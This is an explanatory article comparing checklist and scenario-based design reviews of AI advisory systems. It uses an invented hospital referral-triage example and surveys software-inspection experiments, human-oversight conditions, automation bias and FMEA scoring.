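# Scenario-based design review of AI systems: planning for wrong recommendations that nobody catches

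## What a scenario-based design review asks

In a scenario-based design review, reviewers follow one specific course of events through a system and check how the design responds. The method has roots in software and safety engineering. For an AI system that advises people, the scenario usually begins with a wrong recommendation, and the reviewers work out which part of the design, if any, would stop the harm. Reviewers using a checklist instead check whether the design includes each item on a fixed list.

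In an invented example, a hospital receives referral letters from general practitioners (GPs). An AI tool reads each letter and recommends either "urgent" (an appointment within one month) or "routine" (within twelve months). A clinician sees the recommendation on a screen and confirms or changes it, and the booking system then assigns a date. The two waiting limits come from a five-step scale that *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) used to test 23 language models on 20 constructed letters.

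Few real examples of this arrangement are on the public record. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, found ten studies of language software for sorting outpatient referrals in a search that ended in February 2024. They classed eight as prototypes and only one, from Chile, as in use in a hospital. More recently, the Mayo Clinic, a large US health system, has built a tool that flags urgent referrals. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic triages patient referrals with AI* quotes an operations manager there who values a system that lets staff "quickly review for accuracy".

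### The same tool under two kinds of review

Suppose the invented hospital's checklist includes the item "a human reviews every output". The hospital passes this item by producing genuine evidence, including a workflow diagram and a log that lists the clinician who confirmed each recommendation.

Now suppose it is the Monday after a long holiday weekend, and the clinician has an hour to review 180 letters, or 20 seconds for each. One letter concerns a woman with a long history of osteoarthritis, a degenerative joint condition that can usually wait. In the third paragraph, the GP adds that the joints of both her hands have swollen over six weeks and that she can no longer dress herself. This suggests rheumatoid arthritis, an inflammatory disease in which late assessment is associated with worse long-term joint damage. Roberts's scale classes cases with severe loss of function as urgent, but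 the tool recommends "routine". The screen shows a two-line summary that mentions only the osteoarthritis, with the full letter one click away. The clinician confirms the recommendation after four seconds, the booking system offers a date eleven months away, and the log records a human review.

The checklist review gives the hospital a record of which items are present, absent or not applicable, with the evidence for each. The review is easy to repeat, and its results are easy to compare across systems. The scenario-based review gives the hospital an account of how a wrong recommendation could pass through the system and cause harm. The account shows where the design would interrupt that harm, or that nothing in the design would, and lists the questions and changes that follow.

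A better checklist item, such as "a human reads the full letter before confirming", would also have exposed the gap. But the team needs a reason to write that item, and teams often find one by thinking through a case like this. The scenario method has the opposite weakness, since it covers only the events that somebody thought to propose. One constructed example cannot show which method finds more faults in practice, which would take studies that compare them.

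A *failure scenario* is a concrete sequence that runs from a trigger, through the actions of the system and the people around it, to a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "scenario building" in much the same sense, for laying out the causal steps that link a source of risk to an adverse outcome. A *design control* is a feature, rule or procedure that designers build into the system to prevent, detect, contain or reverse a failure. (Medical-device regulation uses "design controls" differently, for the managed process by which a manufacturer designs a device.) The *reviewer* is the person who is supposed to check an AI recommendation before it takes effect, here the clinician. The term does not refer to the team that reviews the design.

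### Six parts of a scenario

Software architects faced a version of this problem more than twenty years ago, when customers asked for systems that were "secure" or "modifiable" and nobody could say whether a given design qualified. *Quality Attribute Workshops (QAWs), Third Edition* (Barbacci, Ellison and colleagues, 2003), a technical report from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of a system that can take different user interfaces but depends on one operating system. According to the report, whether this system is modifiable depends on which modifications people expect to make. The report therefore replaces the word with a short scenario, such as one in which an improved component comes onto the market and engineers swap it in within two person-weeks.

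"Human oversight" is the same type of term, because whether a design provides it depends on which error the person has to notice and under what conditions. The six-part template that Barbacci and colleagues use to refine a scenario applies to the referral tool with little change (their "artifact stimulated" is called "part affected" here).

| Part | What it records | In the referral example |
|---|---|---|
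| Source | What produces the stimulus | The AI tool that reads the letters |
| Stimulus | The condition that affects the system | A recommendation of "routine" for a letter that should be "urgent" |
| Part affected | The component that has to deal with it | The confirmation screen and the booking system behind it |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | A backlog: 180 letters, one hour, a two-line summary on screen |
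| Response | What the system should then do | The clinician notices the swollen joints and changes the label before the patient receives a date |
| Response measure | How to judge the response | Clinicians correct at least 95 of every 100 such letters before booking |

The figure of 95 is invented, and a real hospital would have to choose and defend its own, but some figure is necessary. Barbacci and colleagues point out that any modification is possible given enough time and money, so a response without a measure places no demand on the architect. Similarly, a clinician could in principle catch any error, so that response needs a measure too. The table uses the *catch rate*, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects or corrects.

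The last two rows describe what the hospital wants. The review team compares them with the current design, in which the summary omits the decisive paragraph and the clinician has 20 seconds. The item about human review hid the fact that nothing in this design makes the desired response likely, and that the hospital has no measurement showing that it happens anyway.

The template also has space for questions and issues, which can be as useful as the six parts. Barbacci and colleagues fill it in for a garage door that must stop within one millisecond when something is in its path, and they ask how large an object must be before the sensor detects it. For the referral tool, a comparable question is how much of a letter the summary can leave out before the clinician has no reasonable chance of spotting a mistake.

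In the original workshop, between 5 and 30 people with a stake in the system each propose at least two scenarios, then vote on the whole set. The facilitators work through the top four or five in detail, which is usually all there is time for. They also make sure that the scenarios cover expected uses, expected changes and unexpected stresses. At the hospital, the backlog is an expected use. An expected change might be a new department whose letters look different from any the tool has handled, and an unexpected stress might be a scanner that drops the second page of every fax. The workshop takes place before the architecture exists, when changes take the least effort. The scenarios can later be used to evaluate the finished architecture and generate test cases, so a hospital that has already bought its tool can still use them.

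### Right or wrong, checked or unchecked

An *unchecked recommendation* takes effect without a check that could have found an error and changed the result, even if someone clicked "approve". A recommendation can be right or wrong, and checked or unchecked, which gives four cases.

| | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation right** | The patient gets the right appointment, at the cost of the clinician's time | The patient gets the right appointment although nobody really looked |
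| **Recommendation wrong** | The clinician has a real chance to correct the label | The wrong label takes effect, and the patient waits |

The definition deliberately disregards whether an operator clicked to accept the output. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) similarly argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that if an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to presume that the process is automated and treat the system accordingly.

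A review concentrates on the bottom right-hand cell because the design has nothing there to stop the tool's mistake from reaching the patient. In the two checked cases, a clinician who reads the whole letter may still miss the tool's error or overturn a correct recommendation (the share of correct recommendations wrongly rejected is the *false rejection rate*). In one rheumatology series that Roberts cites, expert grading of referrals placed roughly one in six truly urgent patients too low. But in these cases a check exists, and an organisation can measure and improve how well it performs.

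The top right-hand cell, a right recommendation that nobody examined, is harmless for the patient but awkward for the hospital, because it looks the same in the log as a wrong recommendation that nobody examined. When the tool is usually right, unexamined right recommendations will greatly outnumber unexamined wrong ones, so months of good outcomes are weak evidence that the confirmation step works. The team therefore assumes from the start that the tool is wrong about this letter and asks what happens next, rather than waiting for somebody to notice an error in live operation.

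The best letters for a scenario are ones that specialists agree are urgent and a tool marks as routine, because that error is outside the ordinary range of professional disagreement. Four rheumatologists who sorted Roberts's letters independently all chose the same category in only half of the cases, but any two of them were within one step of each other 98.3% of the time. "Urgent" and "routine" are two steps apart on the scale. Such a scenario is also realistic. The best models in the test matched the specialists' consensus on 18 of 20 letters, yet Roberts still found that otherwise strong models sometimes rated letters as less urgent than they were, even with detailed instructions.

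### What a real check requires

To decide whether a recommendation counts as checked, a review team needs a test of the checking step itself. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four conditions a person must meet to do that reliably. They hold that oversight is effective if and only if the person meets all four.

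*Access to the relevant information*, which Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, means knowing enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would put it right. The clinician in the example has a summary that omits the decisive fact. The full letter is a click away, but Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure also undermines access, and with 20 seconds per letter the clinician will rarely have time to open it.

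*Power to change the result*, or causal power, means that an intervention has an effect. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. If the hospital's booking system read the tool's original label and ignored the clinician's correction, the "change" button would be a pseudo-option, and the patient would not benefit however carefully the clinician checked. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this as an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

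*Fitness for the task*, which Sterz and colleagues call self-control, means being in a state to pay attention, decide and follow through. Severe lack of sleep prevents this, and so can a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues expressly leave professional competence out of the definition because they see it as simply making a person more likely to meet the other conditions. Even an excellent rheumatologist may not be fit for the task when reviewing the 170th letter of the hour.

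*The right intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight. In a hospital, ordinary incentives matter more than bad faith. A clinician has a reason to confirm the system's recommendation if their manager counts cleared letters, or if they must file a report after every override. Sterz and colleagues note that, for this reason, accountability can either support or undermine the right intentions.

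The paper derives the conditions from conceptual analysis, informed by psychology and law, and does not test them on real reviewers. They are deliberately vague, since "sufficient" information for one task may be too little for another, and the paper treats effectiveness as a matter of degree. On a strict reading, a person with full access would already know that the recommendation was wrong, so a check would have nothing to discover. For a design review, it is more useful to read the conditions as a matter of opportunity and ask whether the information, the working control, the attention and the motive were all within this clinician's reach on that Monday. The recommendation was unchecked if any of these was missing.

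### Following the tool and missing what it leaves out

Even a well-placed reviewer is prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to miss what it left out, despite evidence against it. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, describe automated cues acting as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Sterz and colleagues observe that when a system performs well, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere, and that a long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call learned carelessness. The correct but unchecked recommendations described in the previous section are such a run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability,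 some of which a designer can change.

The bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an *error of commission* by acting on a wrong recommendation, and an *error of omission* by failing to notice a problem because the system did not point it out. The clinician who confirmed the summary in four seconds made both, following the label "routine" and missing the swollen joints that the summary had dropped. With a tool that flagged only urgent letters, a larger share of the errors would be omissions, because the clinician would see no recommendation to disagree with when the tool missed an urgent letter.

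*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that measured the two kinds of error separately, using software that warns of prescribing errors. When the software failed to give an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a comparison group with no software. They also acted on false alerts. Omission errors were more frequent overall, by 13.5%, but the difference was statistically significant at only one of three levels of task difficulty, so the experiment is weak evidence for ranking one kind above the other.

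Because of this distinction, the review team needs to write at least two scenarios. In one, the full letter is on the screen beside a wrong label. In the other, the tool's summary leaves out the decisive paragraph. Requiring clinicians to give a reason for agreeing with "routine" might help in the first case, but in the second it would probably just prompt them to cite the osteoarthritis.

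## Studies comparing checklist and scenario-based review

The referral example shows how a scenario can expose a gap that a checklist item misses. The most direct tests of which method finds more faults in practice come from software inspection, in which several people each read a specification, design or piece of code and report the faults they find. In experiments published from 1995 onwards, researchers gave some readers a checklist and others a scenario, then counted the faults each group found.

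In most of this literature, a "scenario" is a script for the reader to follow, whereas in a scenario-based design review it is a sequence of events in the use of a system. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, warn that readers may confuse the two senses. Below, *reading scenario* means a script for the reader.

### Students and professionals reading requirements

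*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports the first of these experiments, with 48 computer science graduate students in 16 teams of three. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* (Porter and Votta) reports a repeat of the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications equipment company.

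Each team inspected two specifications. One described a system for monitoring the water level in a steam generator (24 pages, 42 known faults), and the other described a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). All the faults were mistakes people had made while writing or adapting the documents, and the researchers planted none. Each reader had up to two hours alone with a document, and the team then met for up to two hours to agree on a single list of faults.

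Teams used one of three methods. Ad hoc readers received only a list of fault types. Checklist readers all received the same detailed questions, which the researchers had collected from several industrial checklists. Each reader on a scenario team followed a different procedure for finding one class of fault: mismatched data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions. The researchers wrote these procedures by replacing checklist items with steps for answering them.

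| Average share of known faults found by a team | Ad hoc | Checklist | Reading scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Across both documents, student teams using scenarios had a detection rate of 51%, compared with 35% for the ad hoc and checklist teams combined. Among professionals, the rates were 38% and 21%. Professionals found fewer faults than students with every method, but scenarios outperformed checklists in both groups.

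The checklist did not help. Among students, checklist and ad hoc teams did not differ significantly. Among professionals, the detailed analysis found that ad hoc teams did significantly better, although Porter and Votta conclude more cautiously that the checklist was "no more effective". Their conclusion is safer because the study had only six professional teams, and each professional figure in the table averages two inspections.

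Scenario readers found more faults than checklist readers, even though the scenarios addressed fewer. Porter and Votta later applied the procedures themselves and estimated that the scenarios addressed about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Porter and colleagues found that students with a reading scenario were better at spotting the faults it targeted and no worse at spotting others.

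Reviewers who have learned a systematic procedure may keep using it after they receive a plain checklist, so the researchers required teams that started with scenarios to use them for the second document too. Teams were assigned at random at the start, but Porter and Votta acknowledge that they could not determine whether the teams that used only scenarios were more able than the others.

The team meetings did not increase the number of faults found. Professionals first noticed about 5% of the faults at the meeting, but the meeting's list omitted almost 7% that somebody had already found alone. People may have talked each other out of real faults, or been unable to reconstruct what they had seen. This is a reason for a hospital reviewing its referral tool to have each participant write down problems before the group discusses them, and to keep the individual lists.

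### Perspective-based reading at Bosch Telecom

Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading of Code*, tested a related technique, perspective-based reading, on program code with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany. In this technique, each reader takes the viewpoint of someone who has to work with the document. One reader, as code analyst, wrote down what each function did and compared this with the specification. The other, as tester, invented test cases, worked through the code by hand with each one, and compared the results with the specification. Checklist readers had 27 questions on one page, such as whether the code uses any variable before giving it a value.

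The developers took part during a training course, in three runs of 20 people. They worked in teams of two with no time limit. Each team used both methods, on different pieces of code, so the researchers could compare the team's results with the two methods. The code came from running products and was almost free of defects, so an experienced developer planted typical ones. The analysis included between 8 and 16 defects in each module.

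Teams found more defects with perspective-based reading in all three runs. The published statistics imply gains of about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points, though the second was not statistically significant. Laitenberger and colleagues combined the runs into an effect size of 1.08. An effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The combined figure also accounts for each team serving as its own comparison. Before that adjustment and a correction for small samples, the effect sizes were 0.79, 0.42 and 1.06, so the advantage is real but varied more between runs than the combined figure suggests.

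Perspective-based reading also took less time per defect than the checklist, although the reading itself sometimes took longer. In the first run, developers spent an average of 146 minutes reading from a perspective and 115 minutes with the checklist. The difference was smaller in the second run and reversed in the third. Counting both reading and meetings, the time per defect fell by roughly 18, 24 and 7 minutes in the three runs, with a combined effect size of 0.84. The savings were statistically significant in all but the third run. The meetings contributed to the savings, perhaps because people who had worked through the code could explain their findings more quickly. In a questionnaire, developers tended to report that they understood the code better after perspective-based reading.

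The experiment compared the two methods with each other, but no group kept to Bosch Telecom's usual practice of informal, individual code checks. It therefore does not show whether the checklist improved on that practice.

*An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection in UML Design* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) reports a controlled experiment in which 18 practitioners reviewed design documents instead of code. The documents used UML, a standard notation for drawing the structure and behaviour of software. Teams using perspective-based reading found on average 58% of the defects, 41% more than checklist teams, and their cost per defect was 58% lower. Design documents are closer than code to what a design review examines, though the group was much smaller than the one at Bosch Telecom.

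### Following a user through a design

*Usage-based reading* is the technique that most resembles a scenario-based design review. Readers receive a set of use cases, short accounts of how somebody gets something done with the system, ranked by their importance to users. They trace the use cases through the design document in that order, reporting anything that would go wrong, until they have covered them all or run out of time. Each scenario is an actual course of events, although it describes ordinary use and not a failure.

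Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin, in *An Experimental Comparison of Usage-Based and Checklist-Based Reading*, compared usage-based reading with an 18-item checklist. The 23 participants were master's students in software engineering, many with practical experience. They inspected a design for a taxi management system that contained 38 faults. Nearly all of these were mistakes made during the design's development, which the researchers had put back. Before the experiment, three people sorted the faults by their importance to users. The most critical class included a fault that stopped the operator from logging in, and the middle class included one that stopped the operator from logging out.

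Usage-based readers found 75% more of the most critical faults than checklist readers and started finding faults about 20 minutes earlier on average. Checklist readers found more of the least important faults, but neither that difference nor the difference in the share of all faults found was statistically significant. Usage-based reading therefore helped mainly by changing which faults people found. Thelin and colleagues suggest that a checklist makes it easier to concentrate on details and harder to examine a design in the abstract.

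This result is partly circular. The researchers ranked the use cases by importance to users and then judged the faults by the same standard, which effectively told one group where the valuable faults were likely to be. They also ordered the checklist items by significance, but a general checklist cannot reflect the priorities of taxi operators. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of tracing events through a design and knowing which events matter most. Reviewers would normally want to do both, and the hospital could rank its own scenarios in the same way, placing a missed case of rheumatoid arthritis above a misspelt department name.

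Thelin, Andersson and colleagues (2004) repeated the comparison in *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* and confirmed the original result. Thelin and Runeson worked on both experiments, so the replication supports the finding but is not fully independent.

### Replications that disagree

Porter and his colleagues gave other researchers their documents and instructions, and several groups repeated the experiment. Those replications supported only part of the original findings, although some later accounts describe them simply as supporting the original.

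In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio found no evidence that readers performed better with scenarios. Regnell and colleagues also report the results of two more replications, one by Miller and colleagues and one by Sandahl and colleagues, both published in 1998.

| Experiment | Participants | Did reading scenarios find more faults than the checklist? |
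|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues | 48 students, United States | Yes |
| Porter and Votta | 18 professionals, United States | Yes |
| Fusaro and colleagues | 30 students, Italy | No significant difference |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 students, Scotland | Yes for cruise control, no significant difference for water level |
| Sandahl and colleagues | 24 students, Sweden | No significant difference |

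Miller's mixed result partly explains why summaries disagree. Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues list it as support for reading scenarios, while Regnell and colleagues class it as inconclusive. It also matters which finding a summary refers to. Fusaro and Miller both confirmed Porter's finding that meetings produced no net gain, and Fusaro also found, like Porter, that checklist readers did no better than ad hoc readers. But two of the three replications failed to reproduce the advantage of scenarios, and the third reproduced it for only one document.

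A non-significant result in a small experiment does not show that two methods are equally good. Hayes combined all five experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate studies, but the results varied too much to represent a single effect. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, the combined result still favoured scenarios, though with much uncertainty. Regnell and colleagues report two explanations for the difference between the American and European results. The American participants knew the specification notation better, and cruise control was more common in American cars. Neither explanation could be tested with the data, but both are plausible, because a reader who is still struggling with the notation has little attention left for a new procedure.

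Experiments with other kinds of reading scenario have also had mixed results. *Data Analysis of the First Two PBR Replications in Readers Project* (Fabbri, Maldonado and colleagues, 2004) compared perspective-based reading with a checklist in two groups of Brazilian undergraduates. In the first group, of 18 students, perspective-based reading did better on one document, but on the other, individuals found a larger share of the defects with the checklist. All of these students used the checklist on the first day and a perspective on the second, so practice and fatigue could have affected the comparison. In an earlier experiment by Cheng and Jeffery, summarised by Laitenberger and colleagues, students with no prescribed method found more defects than students who followed scenarios organised around a program's inputs, files and outputs. Cheng and Jeffery attributed this to differences in the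 students' experience.

Who benefits from perspective-based reading may also depend on experience. Regnell and colleagues describe a study by Shull in which 66 participants used either perspective-based or ad hoc reading. People with low or medium experience found more defects when they read from a perspective, but highly experienced people did not improve significantly. Overall, perspective-based readers found fewer defects per hour. In an experiment at NASA, reading from a perspective helped individuals with general documents but did not help significantly with NASA's own. Fabbri and colleagues cite evidence that experienced inspectors in a familiar field sometimes ignore the procedure and use their own methods.

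More detailed instructions did not improve reviews in a study by Sørumgård, also described by Regnell and colleagues. The 48 participants used either the standard perspective-based instructions or a more detailed version. Those with the detailed version took longer, worked less efficiently, and did not find a significantly larger share of the defects. A hospital that wants its rheumatologists to examine a referral tool should probably give them a concrete case and a question to answer rather than a long script.

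### Why a reading scenario might help

In most of these experiments, scenario teams differed from checklist teams in two ways. Their members worked actively with the document, for example by writing test cases or tracing data, and they divided the work among themselves. Members of a checklist team all asked the same questions, so the advantage of scenarios might come only from dividing the work.

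Regnell and colleagues tested part of this explanation by assigning each of 30 students one of three perspectives (user, tester or designer) and comparing the defects each group found. The groups did not differ significantly in which defects they found, how many they found or how quickly. If dividing the work were responsible, they should have found different defects. A simulation suggested that the experiment was large enough to detect fairly small differences.

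This result fits Porter's finding that scenario readers also caught faults outside their assigned class, and it suggests that much of the benefit comes from having to do something with the document. However, Thelin's usage-based readers all had the same use cases and produced nothing as they read, yet they still outperformed the checklist group, so directing attention to important events may be enough. Fusaro's participants had both specific assignments and active procedures but showed no measurable improvement.

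In a checklist review, a clinician answers the question "Is the review screen adequate?", while in a scenario-based review, the clinician uses the screen to decide what should happen to the woman with swollen joints. The scenario requires the clinician to find out that the decisive paragraph is missing, and it leaves evidence of how the clinician reached that conclusion.

### From software documents to AI designs

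These experiments support scenario-based review of AI systems only indirectly, because none of them compared a checklist with a sequence of events that deliberately began with a wrong automated recommendation. In the referral example, a reading scenario might be "For each item on the confirmation screen, find its source in the letter, then list the parts of the letter that appear nowhere on the screen." A reviewer following this instruction could discover that the summary omits important information without imagining a particular patient. The failure scenario in the previous section instead follows one letter through a wrong recommendation, a rushed confirmation and a late appointment. Usage-based reading is the nearest equivalent in the experiments, but its use cases assume that people are trying to do ordinary work.

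Participants also read requirements, designs and code for conventional software rather than AI systems. A careful reader can often find a fault in such material by comparing one document with another. A referral tool can match its specification perfectly and still recommend "routine" for an urgent letter, because its behaviour also depends on a trained model. Part of the fault may not appear in the design documents. The clinician has 20 seconds per letter because of staffing and a holiday backlog, so a team that reads only the software specification will miss this time limit whichever method it uses.

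The researchers also scored the readers against a list of faults. A design team has no such list for a new AI system, so it must judge whether a proposed scenario describes a serious weakness or something unlikely to happen. The experiments provide little evidence about this judgement. They also ended once participants had reported the faults, so the researchers did not follow the systems into use to see whether the method led to better designs or less harm.

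The checklists in the experiments also differ somewhat from those used in AI reviews. Porter and Votta give the example of a checklist question about what the system does when data arrives faster than it can handle. Answering it requires reviewers to work out how the system responds to an event, which is much more demanding than checking the item "a human reviews every output". A similar question about the number of letters waiting would have drawn attention to the hospital's backlog. Because the experiments' checklists included such a question, we cannot attribute their poor performance to having only questions about whether a feature is present. The experiments also do not show how often those simpler items fail in AI reviews.

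### Studies with AI teams

*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that reads the instructions a developer is writing for a language model, shows news reports about related AI incidents, and suggests uses of the planned system, people it could affect and ways it could harm them. In a study of 42 people who build AI prototypes, after using Farsight, participants listed about four more harms than those who had used a written guide to envisioning harms, but the harms were not rated as more likely or severe. Farsight's suggestions came from a language model that is now several generations old, so the exact difference is mainly of historical interest.

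*AI LEGO* (2025) describes a tool for teams with both technical and non-technical members. Technical staff lay out their development plan as blocks, and their non-technical colleagues examine each stage using a checklist and simulated people played by a language model. In a study, 18 practitioners identified more harms, and more likely ones, with the tool than with ordinary worksheets. The comparison cannot show how much the checklist, the simulated people and the visual plan each contributed.

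Microsoft's HAX Playbook is closer to the failure scenarios in a design review. It helps teams building language-based products generate examples of how their system could go wrong for a user before they build it. *Planning for Natural Language Failures with the AI Playbook* (2021) reports interviews with 12 practitioners at a large technology company, who described teams that did no prototyping, or prototyped only the ideal case, because they lacked tools and time. The evaluation of the Playbook indicated that it could encourage teams to plan for failures and give designers and engineers a common way to discuss them. This is evidence that the tool helps start the discussion, but not that it finds more faults than a checklist.

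The results for Farsight and AI LEGO concern the harms people listed and do not show that anybody improved a design. A hospital team could list delayed treatment, unfair treatment of patients with poor English and loss of trust in the clinic, and still leave the two-line summary unchanged. Longer lists also take longer to work through, and some of that time may be wasted if the additional harms are no more serious than the ones people would have thought of anyway. However, a longer list may also include a harm that everybody had overlooked.

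### The case for checklists

Checklists clearly cover more than scenarios do. Porter's three reading scenarios addressed about half of the faults covered by the checklist, and failure scenarios are narrower still, since each one follows a single course of events. Nobody reviewing the rheumatology letter scenario would be prompted to ask whether the hospital encrypts its backups or has named a person to switch the tool off. If an organisation already knows that every system needs certain features, it is wasteful to rely on someone inventing a scenario for each one.

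A checklist also preserves what people learned from earlier failures. After finding one misleading summary, the hospital can add an item on summaries and apply it to every later tool, even when the reviewers never heard about the original case. Laitenberger and colleagues warn that reviewers may then ignore new types of defect. That risk is real for a new technology, and it is a reason to add another method while keeping the checklist.

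Checklists often take less work to prepare. Thelin's checklist could be used for different systems, whereas somebody had to write use cases for one taxi system and rank them. (The reading scenarios at Bosch Telecom were more general and could be reused for other code.) Checklists are also easy to introduce. More than twice as many Bosch developers found the checklist easier than their usual way of reading as found it harder. A small hospital department without a safety specialist may introduce a one-page list within a month but never organise a workshop.

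A common checklist makes it easy to compare 40 systems, but it does not ensure that two reviewers will find the same faults. At Bosch Telecom, the scores of checklist teams varied more than those of perspective-based teams. Laitenberger and colleagues also point out that a checklist does not require readers to record their analysis, so nobody else can repeat it. Perspective-based readers had to hand in their descriptions and test cases, so the researchers could check that they had followed the method. A worked scenario therefore makes it easier to audit how a reviewer reached an answer, although a completed checklist makes it easy to check that they gave one.

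The checklists in these experiments may also have been weaker than the best ones in use. The Bosch checklist was deliberately generic, and Thelin and colleagues adapted theirs from another experiment because they could not find a suitable industrial one. A checklist that specialists had refined over years of work on similar systems might have done better. But the Bosch reading scenarios were generic too, so the generic checklist does not explain away the difference that Laitenberger and colleagues found.

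### Using both methods

Some of Thelin's students suggested combining the two methods, since one covers more ground and the other looks more closely, but the only direct evidence on mixed teams in these experiments is discouraging. Thelin and colleagues took the faults that each participant had found alone and calculated what every possible team of two to six people would have found together. Teams made up entirely of usage-based readers would have found more of the most critical faults at every team size, even though usage-based and checklist readers found different faults, which should have favoured mixed teams. Mixed teams would have found a slightly larger share of all faults, but only with five or six members.

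The calculation shows the effect of replacing some of a team's usage-based readers with checklist readers. It does not show the effect of one person using both methods, or of a team working through its scenarios and then a checklist. Thelin and colleagues recommend studying such hybrids, for example by attaching a few checklist items to each use case. They think the checklist would need to be adapted for this.

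Porter's procedures are a model for that adaptation, because the researchers wrote them by turning checklist items into tasks for the reader. The hospital could keep "a human reviews every output" on its list and attach the task of taking the rheumatology letter through the confirmation screen in 20 seconds. It could run this task and a few other high-priority scenarios first, while the participants are fresh, then use the rest of the list to look for subjects the scenarios missed. Thelin's usage-based readers had their largest advantage on the most critical faults, and replacing some of them with checklist readers did not help a team find more of these faults. A team with only one afternoon therefore has some reason to cut the general checklist reading before the scenarios, although the evidence on mixed teams comes from a single experiment with students. Mandatory items would still need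 an answer, but one person can collect most of the evidence for them.

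## From a failure scenario to a design control

Once a scenario has exposed a gap, the hospital has to decide what to change, who will change it and how to tell whether the change worked. Safety engineers have two established methods for this. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each part of a system or step of a process can fail, then scores the failures to decide which to address first. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the team starts from a harm and works back to the decisions that could cause it, including those people make when every part works as intended. STPA takes more effort, but it better explains how a competent clinician and a mostly accurate tool can give a patient the wrong appointment.

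### Scoring failures with FMEA

Engineers have used FMEA on the space shuttle and in US nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, divide it into seven steps:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of the process.
2. Identify the *failure modes*, the ways each one can go wrong.
3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
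4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is to occur.
5. Identify the existing controls and score how likely they are to detect the failure.
6. Multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*.
7. Recommend actions, starting with the highest numbers.

One failure mode for the referral tool is labeling an urgent letter "routine". The effect is that a patient with inflammatory arthritis waits eleven months and suffers permanent joint damage, so the team scores severity at 9. The cause is that the tool gives too much weight to the patient's long history of osteoarthritis and too little to her new symptoms. This seems uncommon, so the team scores occurrence at 4.

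The existing control is the clinician. On the detection scale, 1 means the control will almost certainly catch the failure and 10 means it will almost certainly miss it. (Rismani and colleagues word this scale the other way round, but a higher risk priority number indicates a higher risk only if 10 is the worst score.) An experienced rheumatologist confirms every label, so the team chooses 3, and the risk priority number is 9 × 4 × 3 = 108.

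The opposite error, labeling a routine letter "urgent", takes an early appointment away from somebody who needs it. The team scores this error as less severe but more common, and the product of its scores is 120. The team therefore plans to deal with unnecessary "urgent" labels first.

The hospital then tests clinicians by giving them letters with labels that specialists know are wrong. Working at their normal speed, the clinicians often miss the errors, so the team raises the detection score from 3 to 7.

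| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent letter labelled "routine", detection assumed | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Routine letter labelled "urgent" | 4 | 6 | 5 | 120 |
| Urgent letter labelled "routine", detection tested | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |

These scores are invented, but the pattern is realistic. The tool, the patients and the clinicians were the same before and after the test. The score of 3 recorded the team's belief about the clinicians, and this belief pushed the more dangerous failure down the list. The team could guard against this by noting beside each detection score whether it comes from a test, and by entering 10 for any human check that nobody has tested. The missed urgent letter would then have started at 360.

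### Problems with multiplying the scores

The scores are ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as twice as bad. Suppose the team had numbered the ten severity levels 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, keeping them in the same order. With detection still at 3, the urgent letter labelled "routine" would score 81 × 4 × 3 = 972, and the routine letter labelled "urgent" would score 16 × 6 × 5 = 480. This reverses their order, even though the team's judgement of each failure is the same.

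The risk priority number also hides differences that matter. A severe failure that people usually catch (9 × 4 × 3) gets the same number as a mild one that they usually miss (3 × 4 × 9). Nor does a change in the number reliably show how much the risk has changed. If a detection score of 3 meant that clinicians miss 5 of every 100 errors and a score of 7 meant that they miss 60, going from 3 to 7 would let twelve times as many errors through but raise the risk priority number by a factor of only 2.3. A team that wants to know how many patients are affected has to use error rates instead of ranks. The number is a reasonable rough guide for sorting a long list, provided that the three scores stay visible and every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 gets attention whatever its risk priority number.

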